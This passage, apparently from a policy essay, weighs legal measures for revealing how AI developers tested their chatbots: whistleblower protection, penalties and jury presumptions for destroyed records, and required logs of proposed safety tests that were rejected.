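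Employees can reveal information missing from documents, including tests that a company considered and rejected. Legislatures could extend whistleblower protection beyond the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers, for example to a researcher whose managers had cancelled a study of lonely teenagers. Even then, an employee usually couldn't testify about legal advice from the company's lawyers without the company's consent, because attorney-client privilege belongs to the company. Whistleblower protection may also lead a worried company to let fewer people see its test results, which leaves fewer people able to object to them. Leaks can also be selective, as Meta complained about the slides on body image, and the public may form an opinion before seeing the rest of the research.

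Harsher penalties for destroying records would make disappearing messages less attractive. Legislatures or rule-makers could let federal judges tell jurors to presume that lost records were unfavorable to the company, even if it lost them through carelessness rather than on purpose. But jurors would still be guessing what the records showed. They might hold a developer responsible because its crisis tests were missing, and nobody would learn how often the chatbot had failed. Companies would also keep more records to be safe, including users' private conversations.

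Penalties for deleting records do not cover unrecorded conversations or tests that nobody ran. A law could require developers to keep a list of the safety tests their staff proposed, with the reasons for rejecting any of them. A plaintiff could then ask why a developer decided not to test long conversations, for example, and use that decision as evidence. But staff who knew that lawyers might read the list could propose fewer tests in writing.
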